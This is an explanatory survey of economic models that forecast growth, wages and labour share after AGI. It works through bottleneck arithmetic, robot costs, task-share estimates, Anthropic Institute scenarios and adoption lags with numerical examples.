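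Trammell and Korinek, in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, distinguish two kinds of acceleration. In a "Type I growth explosion", the growth rate keeps rising without limit, for example from 10% to 20% to 30%. In a "Type II" explosion, output becomes infinite within a finite time. If the first doubling of output takes eight years and each later one takes half as long as the last, infinitely many doublings fit into 16 years. No physical economy can do this, so a Type II result means the model stops being valid before output becomes infinite. Korinek and Suh's condition produces a Type II explosion.

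Restrepo also lets AI do all research but finds no growth explosion. In his model, output grows at the growth rate of compute (the computing resources that run AI) multiplied by 1 + 1/β. If compute grows by 30% a year and β is 5, output grows by 36% a year. Growth stays at that rate because Restrepo assumes compute grows at a constant rate, however rich the economy becomes. Korinek and Suh let a richer economy build more computers. Their assumption seems more realistic at first, since AI companies already buy more chips when their revenue grows, but Restrepo's may be more accurate if chip factories or power stations can't expand any faster.

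Erdil and Besiroglu examine nine arguments against explosive growth, meaning growth about ten times as fast as today's. These include regulation, production bottlenecks and the difficulty of making AI do what people want. Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at roughly 50%. Since this estimate requires both events, their chance of explosive growth given widespread automation must be higher. For example, if a forecaster thinks widespread automation by 2100 is 70% likely, a 50% chance of both implies a 71% chance of explosive growth if automation occurs.

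### Korinek and Suh's 18%

Korinek and Suh's growth rate of 18% a year comes from a simpler version of their model, in which AI does no research and technology stays fixed, so all of the growth comes from building more machines.

The date of AGI is an input to this model. Korinek and Suh took it from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said in May 2023 that AGI might be 5 to 20 years away. The share of tasks that only people can do falls to zero over 20 years in their baseline scenario and over 5 years in their aggressive scenario. The paper is therefore not evidence that AGI will arrive within 20 years.

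The date determines when growth takes off but has no effect on how fast it eventually becomes. Once AI can do everything, machines can produce more machines without any additional people, and the long-run growth rate is:

(output per unit of capital − depreciation − impatience) / preference for steady consumption

Korinek and Suh set these at 0.50, 0.10, 0.04 and 2, which gives a growth rate of 0.36 / 2, or 18% a year. If a unit of capital produced 0.30 units of output a year instead of 0.50, growth would be 8%.

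The formula also implies that people save 56% of everything the economy produces, while the United States invests roughly a fifth. If people saved 25%, growth in the same model would be 0.25 × 0.50 − 0.10, or 2.5% a year, even though AI could do every job. Much higher saving is plausible, since capital in the model earns 40% a year after depreciation and most income goes to people who own a lot of it. But the 18% growth figure depends on that rise in saving as well as on AGI.

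Wages in the baseline scenario rise slightly at first and then collapse before AI can do everything. As AI takes over tasks, workers crowd into those that remain. The model starts with 4.6 units of capital per worker. If that ratio stayed the same, workers would lose their scarcity value once AI could do 82% of tasks (4.6 / 5.6). More investment delays this point by making workers scarcer relative to capital. In the aggressive scenario, capital has little time to build up, and wages collapse after about three years.

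With Korinek and Suh's starting values, the wage is 1.40. After the collapse, a worker earns 0.50, the same as a unit of capital and 64% less than before.

Wages could recover if AI also did research, because better technology makes both people and machines more productive. The wage would return to 1.40 once technology was 2.8 times as good, which would take a little over seven years at the 15% a year in the earlier example. Scarce land or minerals would push wages down. Korinek and Suh find that if these inputs are fixed and technology stands still, growth eventually stops and wages fall even further.

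### RAND's Tool World and Agent World

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), from RAND, compares AI that assists people with AI that replaces them. It includes both the labour AI adds and its contribution to research. In Tool World, AI makes human researchers more productive but can't work alone. In Agent World, AI can do any job in production or research, and each AI agent in production does the work of one to ten people. Sytsma simulated each world 1,000 times from 2025 to 2045, varying the uncertain inputs.

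| | Mean growth a year | Median growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% |

Sytsma also reports that Agent World's GDP in 2045 is on average about 3.6 times Tool World's, although the text elsewhere says "three times" and "nearly four times". All three figures overstate the typical result, because Agent World's economy becomes thousands of times larger in a few runs, which raises the average. At the median growth gap of 2.6 points, Agent World's economy would be only about 65% larger than Tool World's after 20 years.

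Tool World grows faster in 2% of the runs, when compute is scarce and agents are inefficient. The most important input is the number of agents that each unit of compute can run. Sytsma uses a range of 0.00001 to 0.01, a factor of 1,000, and classes it as highly speculative.

Sytsma's Agent World grows much more slowly than Korinek and Suh's economy, even though AI can replace people completely in both. Agent World invests 20% to 30% of output and spends 0.3% to 10% of GDP on compute, while Korinek and Suh's economy eventually invests more than half of its output. A forecaster who assumes the strongest possible version of AGI can therefore get growth anywhere from about 5% to 18%, depending largely on how much output the economy invests in machines.

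### Wages and the price of compute

In Restrepo's model of wages after AGI, firms in the long run will not pay a person more than the cost of the compute needed to do the same work. As long as AI does some of that work, the wage will not fall much below that cost either, because other firms would offer more to save on compute.

A worked example needs the price of compute. *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, by Damon Binder of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, puts the cost of an eight-chip server at $425,000, including its share of a data centre. The server performs about 30 × 10^15 calculations a second. It costs about $138,000 a year if it lasts five years, its owner requires a 10% return, and electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A full-time job takes 2,000 of the year's 8,760 hours.

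| Calculations per second to replace a person | Cost per year | Cost per hour of work |
|---|---|---|
| 10^15 (Binder's central estimate) | $1,050 | $0.53 |
| 10^16 (low end of Restrepo's range) | $10,500 | $5.25 |
| 10^17 | $105,000 | $53 |
| 10^18 (high end of Restrepo's range) | $1,050,000 | $525 |

If AI needs 10^16 calculations a second to do the job of an accountant who earns $50 an hour, the accountant's pay falls towards the AI's cost of $5.25 an hour. If it needs 10^18, AI costs about ten times as much as the accountant, who keeps the job until AI becomes cheaper.

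These are costs of ownership, and the market price of compute can be higher when chips are scarce. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel says renting an H100 costs more now than three years ago because better models have made its time more valuable. In Restrepo's model, a higher price for compute means higher wages.

How wages reach this level depends on what limits automation. If AI can already do a job but there is too little compute, firms automate gradually and wages change smoothly. If compute is plentiful and developers are still working out how to automate the job, wages can drop suddenly when they succeed. Before that, people whose work AI can't yet do may earn much more than usual.

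Some jobs may never be automated. Restrepo thinks people might keep working in hospitality and live performance, because the economy can grow without expanding those industries. But these workers' pay also stays below the cost of replacing them with AI, since otherwise firms would automate their jobs too.

Total income keeps growing with compute while wages level off, so labour's share of income approaches zero. If all the AI in the economy could do as much work as all the people, people would receive at most half of income. With ten times as much AI, they would receive at most 9%, and with a hundred times as much, at most 1%.

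Restrepo also finds that workers as a group earn more than they did before AGI, while in Korinek and Suh's model they lose 64% of their pay. The results differ because the models have different starting points. Restrepo's economy starts without computers or any other capital. He argues that people could always set up a zone without AI and produce as they did before, so competition keeps their pay at least that high. In Korinek and Suh's economy, workers start with plenty of machines and earn 1.40. Without the machines they would earn only 0.50, which is exactly what they earn after full automation. Today's workers rely on machines, buildings and land, and people in a zone without AI would have to compete with AI firms for these. Restrepo acknowledges that his argument fails when other resources are scarce. A forecast for real workers therefore shouldn't rely on his result that total wages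 rise.

The labour share might not fall to zero if people value human work for its own sake. In the interview with Patel, the economist Alex Imas describes an experiment in which people were willing to pay much more for a unique art print by a person than for one by AI. The price of the human print fell sharply when there were 500 copies, so the premium may depend on feeling connected to the artist. Imas thinks the same could apply to a doctor who delivers a diagnosis in person, even if AI does the rest of the job.

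Phil Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, replies that a Mongolian in the distant past could have predicted that people would run out of uses for horses and yogurt and spend all their money on singers. But people found new things to buy, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending. Trammell expects this to happen again but says it could go either way. Neither economist has good data on how much extra people would pay to have a human do the work, and Imas says collecting it should be a priority.

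### From office work to physical work

Most definitions of AGI cover only cognitive work, so a forecaster who uses any of these models also needs a reason to think that robots will automate physical work. In the AI Frontiers essay *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) argues that they will. People have handled radioactive material with remotely controlled machines since the late 1940s, and surgeons now operate remotely. AI that can do every remote job could therefore do this physical work too.

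Binder expects the robots to be cheap. A humanoid robot has parts similar to a car's, and Binder assumes a price of $30,000. If it does work that would cost $30 an hour, it pays for itself after 1,000 hours, or six weeks of working day and night. If it works only a person's 40-hour week, it pays for itself in about six months.

Binder estimates growth by calculating the fastest rate at which an economy can reproduce its own machines. The calculation uses government tables of what 402 American industries buy from each other and data on the equipment each industry uses. Suppose factories and robots worth $100 can produce another $90 worth in a year, while $10 worth wears out. If their owners reinvest everything, the stock grows by 80% a year.

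Binder finds that the whole economy's output could double about once a year, even with 2017 production methods and no new inventions. If owners reinvest only half of output, it doubles every 20 months. These figures measure physical goods, and Binder doesn't convert them into GDP because prices would change too much. They are also long-run rates. The first doubling would take several years because today's economy has few robots and produces mostly consumer goods and services. Electricity supply alone would take about four years.

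In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Moorhouse (2026) interviewed Binder about this work. A reader who reposted the interview on a forum commented that the analysis shows that an industrial explosion is possible, but very little about how likely it is. That is a fair description of the growth calculation, because it starts by assuming that robots can do the work.

Binder defends that assumption in *The AI industrial explosion part 5*, which breaks down the work that a self-reproducing industrial economy would need. More than half is paperwork, coordination and other tasks that need no body or would no longer be necessary. Another 6% is driving or operating machines, and 8% is inspecting and measuring. The remaining 33% requires movement and manual skill. Half of that is in factories, about a third is outdoors, and the rest is maintenance and repair. Binder guesses that today's robots couldn't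 do a few percent of all the tasks even with AGI in control, especially repairs that people do by touch in places they can't see.

Robot hands are the most obvious weakness. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* reports that a human hand has around 17,000 touch receptors, while one robot hand has 17 sensors and another has 94. An average man can lift 20 kg with one hand, compared with 9 kg for NASA's Robonaut 2 hand. Smarter AI could help design better hands, but engineers would still have to build each design and test how it holds up over a month of heavy use. Robots also lack training data comparable to the huge collection of text that language models learn from.

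A commenter on that article replies that people can learn to control an unfamiliar robot within hours, so a very capable AI should need little robot training data. Binder similarly points out that people with split-hook prostheses, which are two rigid fingers with almost no sense of touch, can farm and weld. Both replies are good evidence that a clever operator can do a lot with clumsy hands, but weaker evidence about cost, because remotely controlled robots are still slow and the demonstrations Binder cites are mostly light housework.

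Durability is a more serious problem for the growth calculation. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about robotics, debate when AI could maintain and expand itself without people. Lee points out that a human body can work for decades, while a prototype robot may need repairs after a few days. Binder's six weeks is also the shortest life at which the robot is worth buying. If a $30,000 robot lasts only a week of continuous work, it costs $179 an hour, six times as much as the worker. If it lasts three years, it costs just over $1 an hour, before electricity and repairs. The calculation therefore depends on whether engineers can make robots last for months or years in mines and on building sites, which demonstrations of a few minutes can't show.

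Lee also argues that physical technologies spread slowly even after they work. Six years before the debate, he saw Starship's delivery robots carrying lunches around a university campus and expected them to be everywhere soon. The company has grown a lot since then, but the robots are still not everywhere. He thinks nobody has yet built a robot with human abilities, and that it would take 10 to 20 years to get from the first one to hundreds of millions of affordable ones. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks today's robots mainly lack intelligence, as self-driving cars did. She thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, and his median is 50 years.

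Their dates are for an event more demanding than a growth forecast requires. An economy could grow very fast while people still do some manual work, and the first stage of that growth might not need robots. Forethought's note *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) suggests that AI could begin by directing human workers. A summary of the note estimates that this could increase physical output tenfold within a few years. Forethought calls the note rough and is less confident in its conclusions than usual. Tenfold seems optimistic, because builders with better instructions would still have the same supply of cranes and concrete.

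Binder makes a good case that AGI would eventually lead to capable robots, but Lee's examples give reason to doubt that they would arrive within two or three years. A forecaster should therefore use a separate, later date for physical work and count the years in between as part of the deployment delay.

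## Work out growth if some work still needs people or time

If AI could do all reasoning, people would still have to nurse patients, lay cables and manage a class of eight-year-olds. A drug trial that follows patients for five years would also still take five years, however clever its designers were. A forecaster who assumes only that AI can do all reasoning therefore has to work out how much the remaining work and waiting would limit growth.

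### A bottleneck with numbers

Suppose half of all spending goes on cognitive work and half on physical work. Set the elasticity of substitution between them at 0.5, the value that Korinek and colleagues use between tasks. Total output is then the harmonic mean of the two:

Output = 2 / (1/C + 1/P)

C is the amount of cognitive work and P the amount of physical work. Both start at 1, so output also starts at 1. In the table, AI increases C while P stays the same.

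| Cognitive work | Total output | Share of spending on cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 2 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 10 | 1.82 | 9% |
| 100 | 1.98 | 1% |
| Unlimited | 2.00 | 0% |

Even unlimited cognitive work only doubles total output. If the doubling takes ten years, it adds 7 percentage points to annual growth, and if it takes twenty, it adds 3.5. With ordinary growth of 2% as well, the economy would grow by about 9% or 5.5% a year until the doubling was complete, and by 2% a year after that.

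Ten times as much cognitive work raises output by 82%, but a further tenfold increase adds only another 9%. In this model, then, whether AI matches people or far exceeds them makes little difference, unless the better AI also finds ways to speed up physical work.

The elasticity makes a much bigger difference. If s is the share of spending on cognitive work and σ is the elasticity, the most that output can multiply is:

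Ceiling = (1 − s)^(−σ / (1 − σ))

| Elasticity | Ceiling, with s at 50% | Growth from AI if it takes ten years | If it takes twenty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.26 times | 2.3% a year | 1.2% a year |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 7.2% a year | 3.5% a year |
| 0.8 | 16 times | 32% a year | 15% a year |
| 1 or more | None | No limit | No limit |

Physical work is still a bottleneck at an elasticity of 0.8, because that is below 1, but the ceiling is so high that it hardly matters for a forecast to 2040. If a forecaster writes that "bottlenecks will limit growth" without giving an elasticity, readers can't tell how much.

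Some historical evidence supports a low elasticity. If the elasticity is below 1, spending on something should shrink as a share of income as its price falls. The growth economist Charles Jones applies this to computers in slides for the Hoover Institution (2025). Computers have become far cheaper and are now used everywhere, but information technology has stayed between about 2% and 3.2% of American GDP since 1985. If people could easily replace other inputs with computing, that share should have grown a great deal.

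The calculation also leaves out that workers can change jobs. If AI does all the cognitive work, the people who used to do it could move to physical work and double the amount that gets done. The ceiling would then be four times today's output instead of two, or growth of 15% a year over ten years. But an accountant can't become an electrician in a month, and twice as many electricians would need twice as many vans and tools. The ceiling at this elasticity is probably between two and four times today's output.

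Growth can still reach double digits when there is a bottleneck, but the bottleneck limits how long it can last. Erdil and Besiroglu count rapid automation as one of three separate sources of explosive growth, and output that doubled in three years would grow 26% a year. So the forecaster has to choose how many years output takes to reach its ceiling, as well as the ceiling itself.

### Physical capital

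*(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025) gives the best-developed version of this argument. It divides production into an intelligence sector, which covers work that people can do remotely, and a physical sector. Each sector combines labour with its own kind of capital, and workers move freely between the two. In the model, AI can replace people completely in the intelligence sector, where capital grows as fast as the computer industry. The physical sector's capital, such as machines and buildings, grows much more slowly.

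Their baseline uses an elasticity of substitution below 1 between the sectors, a value other economists estimated for labour and capital in manufacturing. Returns to intelligence therefore "saturate". For example, a car factory with a smarter controller wastes less metal, but it can't make cars faster than its presses can stamp the parts.

In the baseline, wages first rise because cheap intelligence makes everyone more productive, then fall as workers crowd into physical jobs. When AI capital doubles every six months, wages keep rising throughout automation and level off some time after it is complete. Faster growth in AI capital can therefore be better for workers in this model, because output grows quickly enough to outweigh the crowding. Kording and Marinescu also find that if remote services can easily replace physical ones, output is higher but wages are lower at high levels of automation.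 For example, a country where people accept AI tutors in place of classroom teaching would grow faster, but its teachers would earn less.

Kording and Marinescu offer weak evidence for saturation when they note that people with higher IQs are not proportionately more successful. Each person has one body and 24 hours in a day, so we can learn little from this comparison about a million AI researchers working at once. The modest growth that followed the fall in computer prices is better evidence, because it comes from a whole economy in which an input became cheap.

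Researchers also draw the line between the sectors in different places. Kording and Marinescu class surgery and classroom teaching as physical, because somebody has to be in the room. Korinek and colleagues put doctors and teachers in their cognitive group, which makes up 62.4% of employment. At an elasticity of 0.5, a cognitive share of 60% gives a ceiling of 2.5 times today's output, compared with 2 times for a share of 50%. If output reached the ceiling in ten years, this difference in classification alone would raise annual growth from 7.2% to 9.6%.

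If robots that build robots arrive as quickly as some researchers expect, physical capacity, P, will no longer be fixed, and the ceiling will rise as P grows. The saturation argument is therefore strongest for the years after AI can reason but before robots can do physical work.

### Bottlenecks in research

The same arithmetic applies to research, which most people who expect lasting acceleration think will drive it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones treat AI as the latest stage in 200 years of automation. They argue that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve", and they extend this to the production of ideas. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* gives the example of a scientist who has to summarise papers and pipette fluids into test tubes. If each task takes half of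 the scientist's time and AI does the summarising instantly, research goes twice as fast. To go ten times as fast, the laboratory would also need to make the pipetting five times as fast.

Jones has since extended the argument in a paper with Christopher Tonetti on how "weak links" restrain growth. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* praises it as a way to measure how much past growth came from automation but doubts that it will change any optimist's mind. Jones and Tonetti use building blocks that a growth economist would have known ten years ago, none of them specific to AI. An optimist who thinks AI will soon do the pipetting too has no reason to accept that the tasks that restrained growth in the past will keep doing so.

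### Checking AI's work

People may also have to check that AI has done a job properly. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that this checking becomes the main limit on growth, because the cost of automating work falls faster than the cost of verifying it. The paper calls the difference between what AI agents can do and what people can afford to check the "Measurability Gap". If firms use AI's work without checking it, the economy could produce a lot of output that looks valuable but isn't.

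Suppose an accountant takes 60 minutes to prepare a set of accounts, and AI prepares them instantly at no cost. If the accountant still needs 15 minutes to check each set, productivity rises fourfold but no further, however much the AI improves. If checking takes 27 minutes, productivity rises about 2.2-fold, the same as the gain per task in the most extreme scenario that Korinek and colleagues consider.

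The limit applies to work such as legal opinions and bridge designs, where an error can be expensive and may stay hidden for years. It is weaker where a computer can do the checking, as with mathematical proofs written in a language such as Lean. Firms can also check a sample, as factories do with bolts. AI could check other AI, although copies that share a blind spot would miss each other's mistakes. The framework is a theory and does not measure how much human checking AI's work needs. Forecasters can best use it by asking, for each type of work, how many minutes of a person's time an hour's worth of AI output still takes.

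### The task-share method

Economists who expect small effects often estimate the share of tasks AI affects and multiply it by the cost saving on each. This method relies on Hulten's theorem, under which a small fall in the cost of an activity raises economy-wide productivity in proportion to that activity's share of spending. If accounting is 1% of all spending and becomes 30% cheaper, productivity rises by 0.3%.

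The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out the inputs of two papers from 2024 that use the same formula, one by Daron Acemoglu and one by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel:

Gain in total factor productivity (TFP) = exposed tasks × share profitable to automate × cost saving × labour's share of costs

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed to AI, as a share of GDP | 20% | 60% |
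| Share of those that firms can profitably automate | 23% | 50% |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share, adjusted for exposure | 53.5% | 57% |
| **TFP gain over ten years** | **0.66%** | **6.8%** |

No single input differs by more than a factor of three, but the results differ by a factor of ten because the differences multiply. (Acemoglu's better-known figure of 0.71% comes from using 57% for labour's share.)

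Acemoglu's inputs describe AI as it stood in 2024, so his 0.66% estimate doesn't show what would happen if AI mastered reasoning. A forecaster can keep his formula and change the inputs. If AI can do all cognitive work (60% of all work), firms profitably automate 80% of that, and each automated task becomes 60% cheaper, then with labour's share at 57%, TFP rises by 16% over ten years.

To get from TFP to GDP, the forecaster has to add the investment that higher productivity attracts. If capital grows in line with output, dividing the TFP gain by a labour share of 60% gives a rise in GDP of about 27%, or 2.4% a year. With ordinary growth of 2%, the total is roughly 4.5% a year, so strong assumptions about AI can still lead to moderate growth.

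Hulten's theorem is exact only for very small changes. If cognitive work is half of spending and becomes 90% cheaper, the formula gives a gain of 0.5 × 90%, or 45%. The bottleneck model gives 82% if workers stay where they are and 131% if they can move freely. Measuring the saving in logarithms, as Korinek and colleagues do, gives 216%, which is too high. The methods nearly agree for savings of around 30%, but for AI that makes cognitive work almost free, a forecaster should use the full production function instead.

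### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios

Korinek and colleagues do this in the scenarios that Anthropic published through its Anthropic Institute in September 2026. Their model has no date on which AGI arrives. AI takes over a growing share of work, and a forecaster describes its progress with five numbers:

- the share of all tasks that AI affects
- how often people or firms actually use AI for those tasks
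- how much more productive AI makes each task
- how much of the use is automation, where AI does the task alone, rather than assistance
- how many new tasks for people appear for each one that AI automates

Multiplying the first two numbers gives the share of the economy's work that AI performs. In the model, AI's reach in mid-2026 is 14% of tasks and its use is 10% of those, so it performs 1.4% of all work. The 14% comes from records of how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The 10% draws on a Census Bureau survey in which 18% of firms used AI. Korinek and colleagues lowered the 18% to 10% because a firm that uses AI usually does so for only a few tasks.

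All three scenarios start from there and follow S-shaped curves to 2030. The share of tasks that AI affects cannot exceed 62.4%, the cognitive group's share.

| At the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI affects | – | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Use of AI within those tasks | – | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| All work done with AI | – | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain per task | – | 35% | 57% | 123% |
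| Share of AI use that is automation | – | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per task automated | – | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **GDP, compared with no AI** | – | **+1.6%** | **+8.3%** | **+32.4%** |
| **GDP growth over the past year** | **2.0%** | **2.4%** | **5.4%** | **15.4%** |
| **Labour share** | **60.0%** | **59.4%** | **56.1%** | **45.2%** |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | – | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
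| Cognitive jobs since mid-2026 | – | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| **Unemployment, all workers** | **3.8%** | **3.9%** | **4.6%** | **11.9%** |

In the extreme scenario, AI does 30% of all work, which is almost half of today's cognitive work. To get there from 1.4%, AI's share of work would have to double about every nine and a half months. It doubles about every 13 months in the substantial scenario and about every 28 months in the modest one. Readers can compare these rates with new surveys of AI use, which is a big advantage over a premise such as "AGI by 2030".

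The modest scenario is close to Acemoglu's calculation. AI does 4% of work, compared with 4.6% in his, and TFP rises by 0.7%. In the substantial scenario, TFP rises by 3.1% but GDP rises by 8.3%, mainly because firms add 13.8% more capital. That 8.3% is higher than Acemoglu's 0.66% mostly because the scenario assumes more AI, but partly because it measures GDP rather than TFP.

Capital matters even more in the extreme scenario, where the capital stock ends up 56% larger than it would have been without AI. That baseline stock would be worth 3.5 years of US output, so the addition is worth almost two years of output. Firms would have to build it in three and a half years, on top of their ordinary investment. Korinek and colleagues admit that this is more than past saving rates would supply. They defend the figure by arguing that much of the new capital is computing, which investors finance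 in a world market and developers build within a year or two.

That defence is reasonable for a few hundred billion dollars, but much harder to accept for two years of national output. Korinek and colleagues also ran the scenario with capital only a third as responsive to its price. GDP is then 21% higher than it would be without AI, instead of 32% higher, and the average wage is 9.2% lower than it would be without AI, instead of 9.7% higher. Owners of machines keep more of the gain when machines are scarce. A forecaster who finds the investment boom implausible should therefore expect less growth and lower wages from the same AI.

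Unemployment depends on how quickly wages adjust. The model assumes that each year, cognitive workers' wages move halfway to the level at which all of them would have jobs. In the extreme scenario, if wages adjusted immediately, cognitive unemployment would be 2.6%, but cognitive pay would be 42% below its path without AI. If wages hardly moved, unemployment would reach 24% and pay would be 2.8% above that path. Workers also change occupations slowly. In normal times, about one in seven unemployed people who find work moves between cognitive and other occupations, and such moves are much harder in the extreme scenario.

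Electricians and carers gain because their work is the bottleneck. Total spending on their work rises by nearly as much as cognitive workers lose, while income from capital rises by 81%. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP would keep cognitive workers' income where it would have been without AI. That is roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined, and governments have never made transfers on that scale in response to a new technology.

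Korinek and colleagues also asked 10,980 American adults in August 2026 about the model's main inputs and ran the answers through the model. In the median result, GDP is 8.6% above its path without AI, which is close to the substantial scenario. About 30% of people expected AI to save no time on a task suited to it, while 49% expected it to cut the time by at least half. The public has no special knowledge of AI's future, so the survey is better evidence of how widely reasonable inputs can differ than of which scenario will occur.

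The scenarios end in 2030, largely because they leave out advances in robotics. The 15.4% is therefore the growth rate in the last year of a steep path, and extending it through the 2030s would be a mistake. At that rate output would double in about five years, reaching the full gain that the simple bottleneck calculation allows.

### The case for 4–5%

Many people who work on AI predict very fast economic growth. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested 10–15% a year, and a researcher at the company has advised people to expect the economy to double repeatedly in the 2030s. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, think growth this fast is extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years, even though they expect AI's abilities to keep growing explosively. They propose 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline but do not call it a forecast.

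Moll and Imas advise people to think first about how rich a country will be and then work out the growth rate. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7% a year. At 16.6% a year, it would be ten times as large after 15 years and a hundred times after 30. Growth would also take time to speed up. If it climbed steadily from 2%, it would have to pass 7% by the fifteenth year for the economy to double.

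This is a good way to catch careless predictions, but a forecast isn't wrong just because its number is large. China's economy roughly quadrupled in 15 years at its fastest, which would have sounded absurd in advance. China was catching up with technology that existed elsewhere, so its growth is not a close precedent, but it shows that factories, roads and institutions can expand at 10% a year.

The main argument is that double-digit growth requires five things to be true together:

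- Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things AI can produce.
- Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much of the gain.
- AI automates research, and technology improves explosively as a result.

The condition about spending applies the bottleneck argument to what customers buy. If people respond to cheap software by spending more on restaurants, nursing and houses in good locations, the automated part becomes a smaller share of the economy. Moll and Imas count messy jobs, scarce physical inputs and services that people value for the human relationship as bottlenecks.

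The condition about buyers comes up less often in discussions of growth. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, on Imas's website, examines who will buy the additional output if AI does most work and wages collapse. Firms that expect weak demand may stop investing, and the economy could shrink. All income still goes to somebody, and if owners of capital receive it, they can keep demand up by spending it on yachts or more data centres. The danger is that they do neither for several years. Korinek and colleagues leave this kind of slump out of their model, so their 15.4% depends on it not happening.

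If each of the five conditions had a 70% chance and they were independent, the chance of all five would be 17%. They are probably not independent, because AI good enough to automate research would also speed up automation elsewhere. The condition about research may also be unnecessary, since double-digit growth requires explosive research to last, but not to continue for a few years. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, growth reaches 15.4% although faster research raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6%.

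Another model also makes the case for 4–5% look weaker. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that simulations with its GATE model produce explosive growth. Adding bottlenecks, such as workers who are slow to move to new work, nervous investors and too little investment in research, slowed growth less than the modellers expected. They conclude that nobody should be highly confident that explosive growth will or won't happen.

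Moll has bet money on his view, and Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) gives the terms. Three people, including the philosopher William MacAskill, bet $60,000 that American GDP per person will rise by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. Moll and Andrew Ho bet $240,000 that it will not. Only growth above the previous peak counts, so a rebound from a recession would not settle the bet.

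At these odds, the bet is fair if the chance of such a year is 20%. Both sides may think the chance is further from 20% than the odds suggest. If MacAskill's side won, they would probably already be much richer, so an extra dollar would mean less to them. The bet is also a poor test of the 4–5% baseline, because Moll would win even if growth reached 14%.

### Adoption lags

Time limits growth even when there is no shortage of workers. The first commercial power station opened in 1882, but steam supplied more of American industry's power than electricity did until 1920, according to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*. Factory owners had working steam engines and buildings designed around them, so many had little reason to rebuild until the equipment wore out.

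AI has spread much faster, measured by the share of firms that use it. The economist Nick Bloom and colleagues drew on surveys of 6,000 executives and found that about 70% of firms use AI, according to a Princeton (2026) summary. But executives use it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, less than 4% of a 40-hour week, and they report little effect on productivity or jobs over the past three years. The share of firms using AI therefore greatly overstates how much work it does.

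### Cunningham's two replies

Cunningham thinks neither bottlenecks nor slow adoption would prevent extraordinary growth after AGI. His definition of AGI covers every task, including physical ones, so if some essential work still needs people, AGI has not arrived. He concludes that economists who expect modest growth because of bottlenecks must believe AGI is decades away, and he wants to know why they are so confident.

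The reply is correct under Cunningham's definition. It assumes that every bottleneck is something AI cannot yet do. That is true of pipetting, plumbing and most checking, but not of a law that requires a human doctor's signature, a patient who wants to talk to a person, or a five-year drug trial. On the legal point, Cunningham argues that firms would have huge incentives to evade such rules. He also accepts that land, energy and minerals would eventually limit growth.

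For most forecasts, the reply shifts the disagreement to when AGI will arrive. Defining AGI as AI that can do cognitive work doesn't rule out bottlenecks, because the definition leaves out physical work. Cunningham's definition rules out most of them, but a forecaster who adopts it must use a date for AI that can do everything, which is probably years later.

His reply about adoption supposes that the economy's potential output, what it could produce if everyone used AI fully, doubles every year. Actual output closes only 3.5% of the gap each year, so a fixed gap would take about 20 years to halve. In the first year, potential output rises from 1 to 2 and actual output rises from 1 to 1.035. In the second year, potential output is 4, the gap is almost 3, and actual output rises by another 0.104. Growth in the first five years is 3.5%, 10%, 21%, 37% and 56%, and at the end of the fifth year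 the economy is nearly three times its original size. Eventually actual output also doubles every year, about four years behind potential output.

The calculation assumes that potential output doubles every year. That requires AI workers that can replace people in every job, plus enough machines and energy for them to use. The calculation also assumes that the economy can close 3.5% of the gap however large the gap becomes. In the fifth year, firms would have to add slightly more production than the original economy's total output.

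The table changes these assumptions one at a time. In the "proportional" column, the economy closes 3.5% of the gap measured in doublings instead of dollars, so an economy at 1/32 of its potential is five doublings short. The last column uses the bottleneck calculation, in which unlimited cognitive work doubles potential output once. All figures exclude ordinary growth.

| Year | Cunningham's case | Proportional gap | Potential output grows 20% a year | Potential output doubles once |
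|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5% | 2.5% | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| 2 | 10% | 4.9% | 1.5% | 3.3% |
| 3 | 21% | 7.3% | 2.4% | 3.0% |
| 4 | 37% | 9.6% | 3.4% | 2.9% |
| 5 | 56% | 12% | 4.5% | 2.7% |
| **Output after five years** | **2.9 times** | **1.4 times** | **1.13 times** | **1.16 times** |

Cunningham is right that slow adoption alone can't keep growth low for long if potential output doubles every year. Even with a proportional gap, growth passes 10% in the fifth year. But with a bottleneck and the same rate of adoption, growth never exceeds 3.5% and slows from the second year on.

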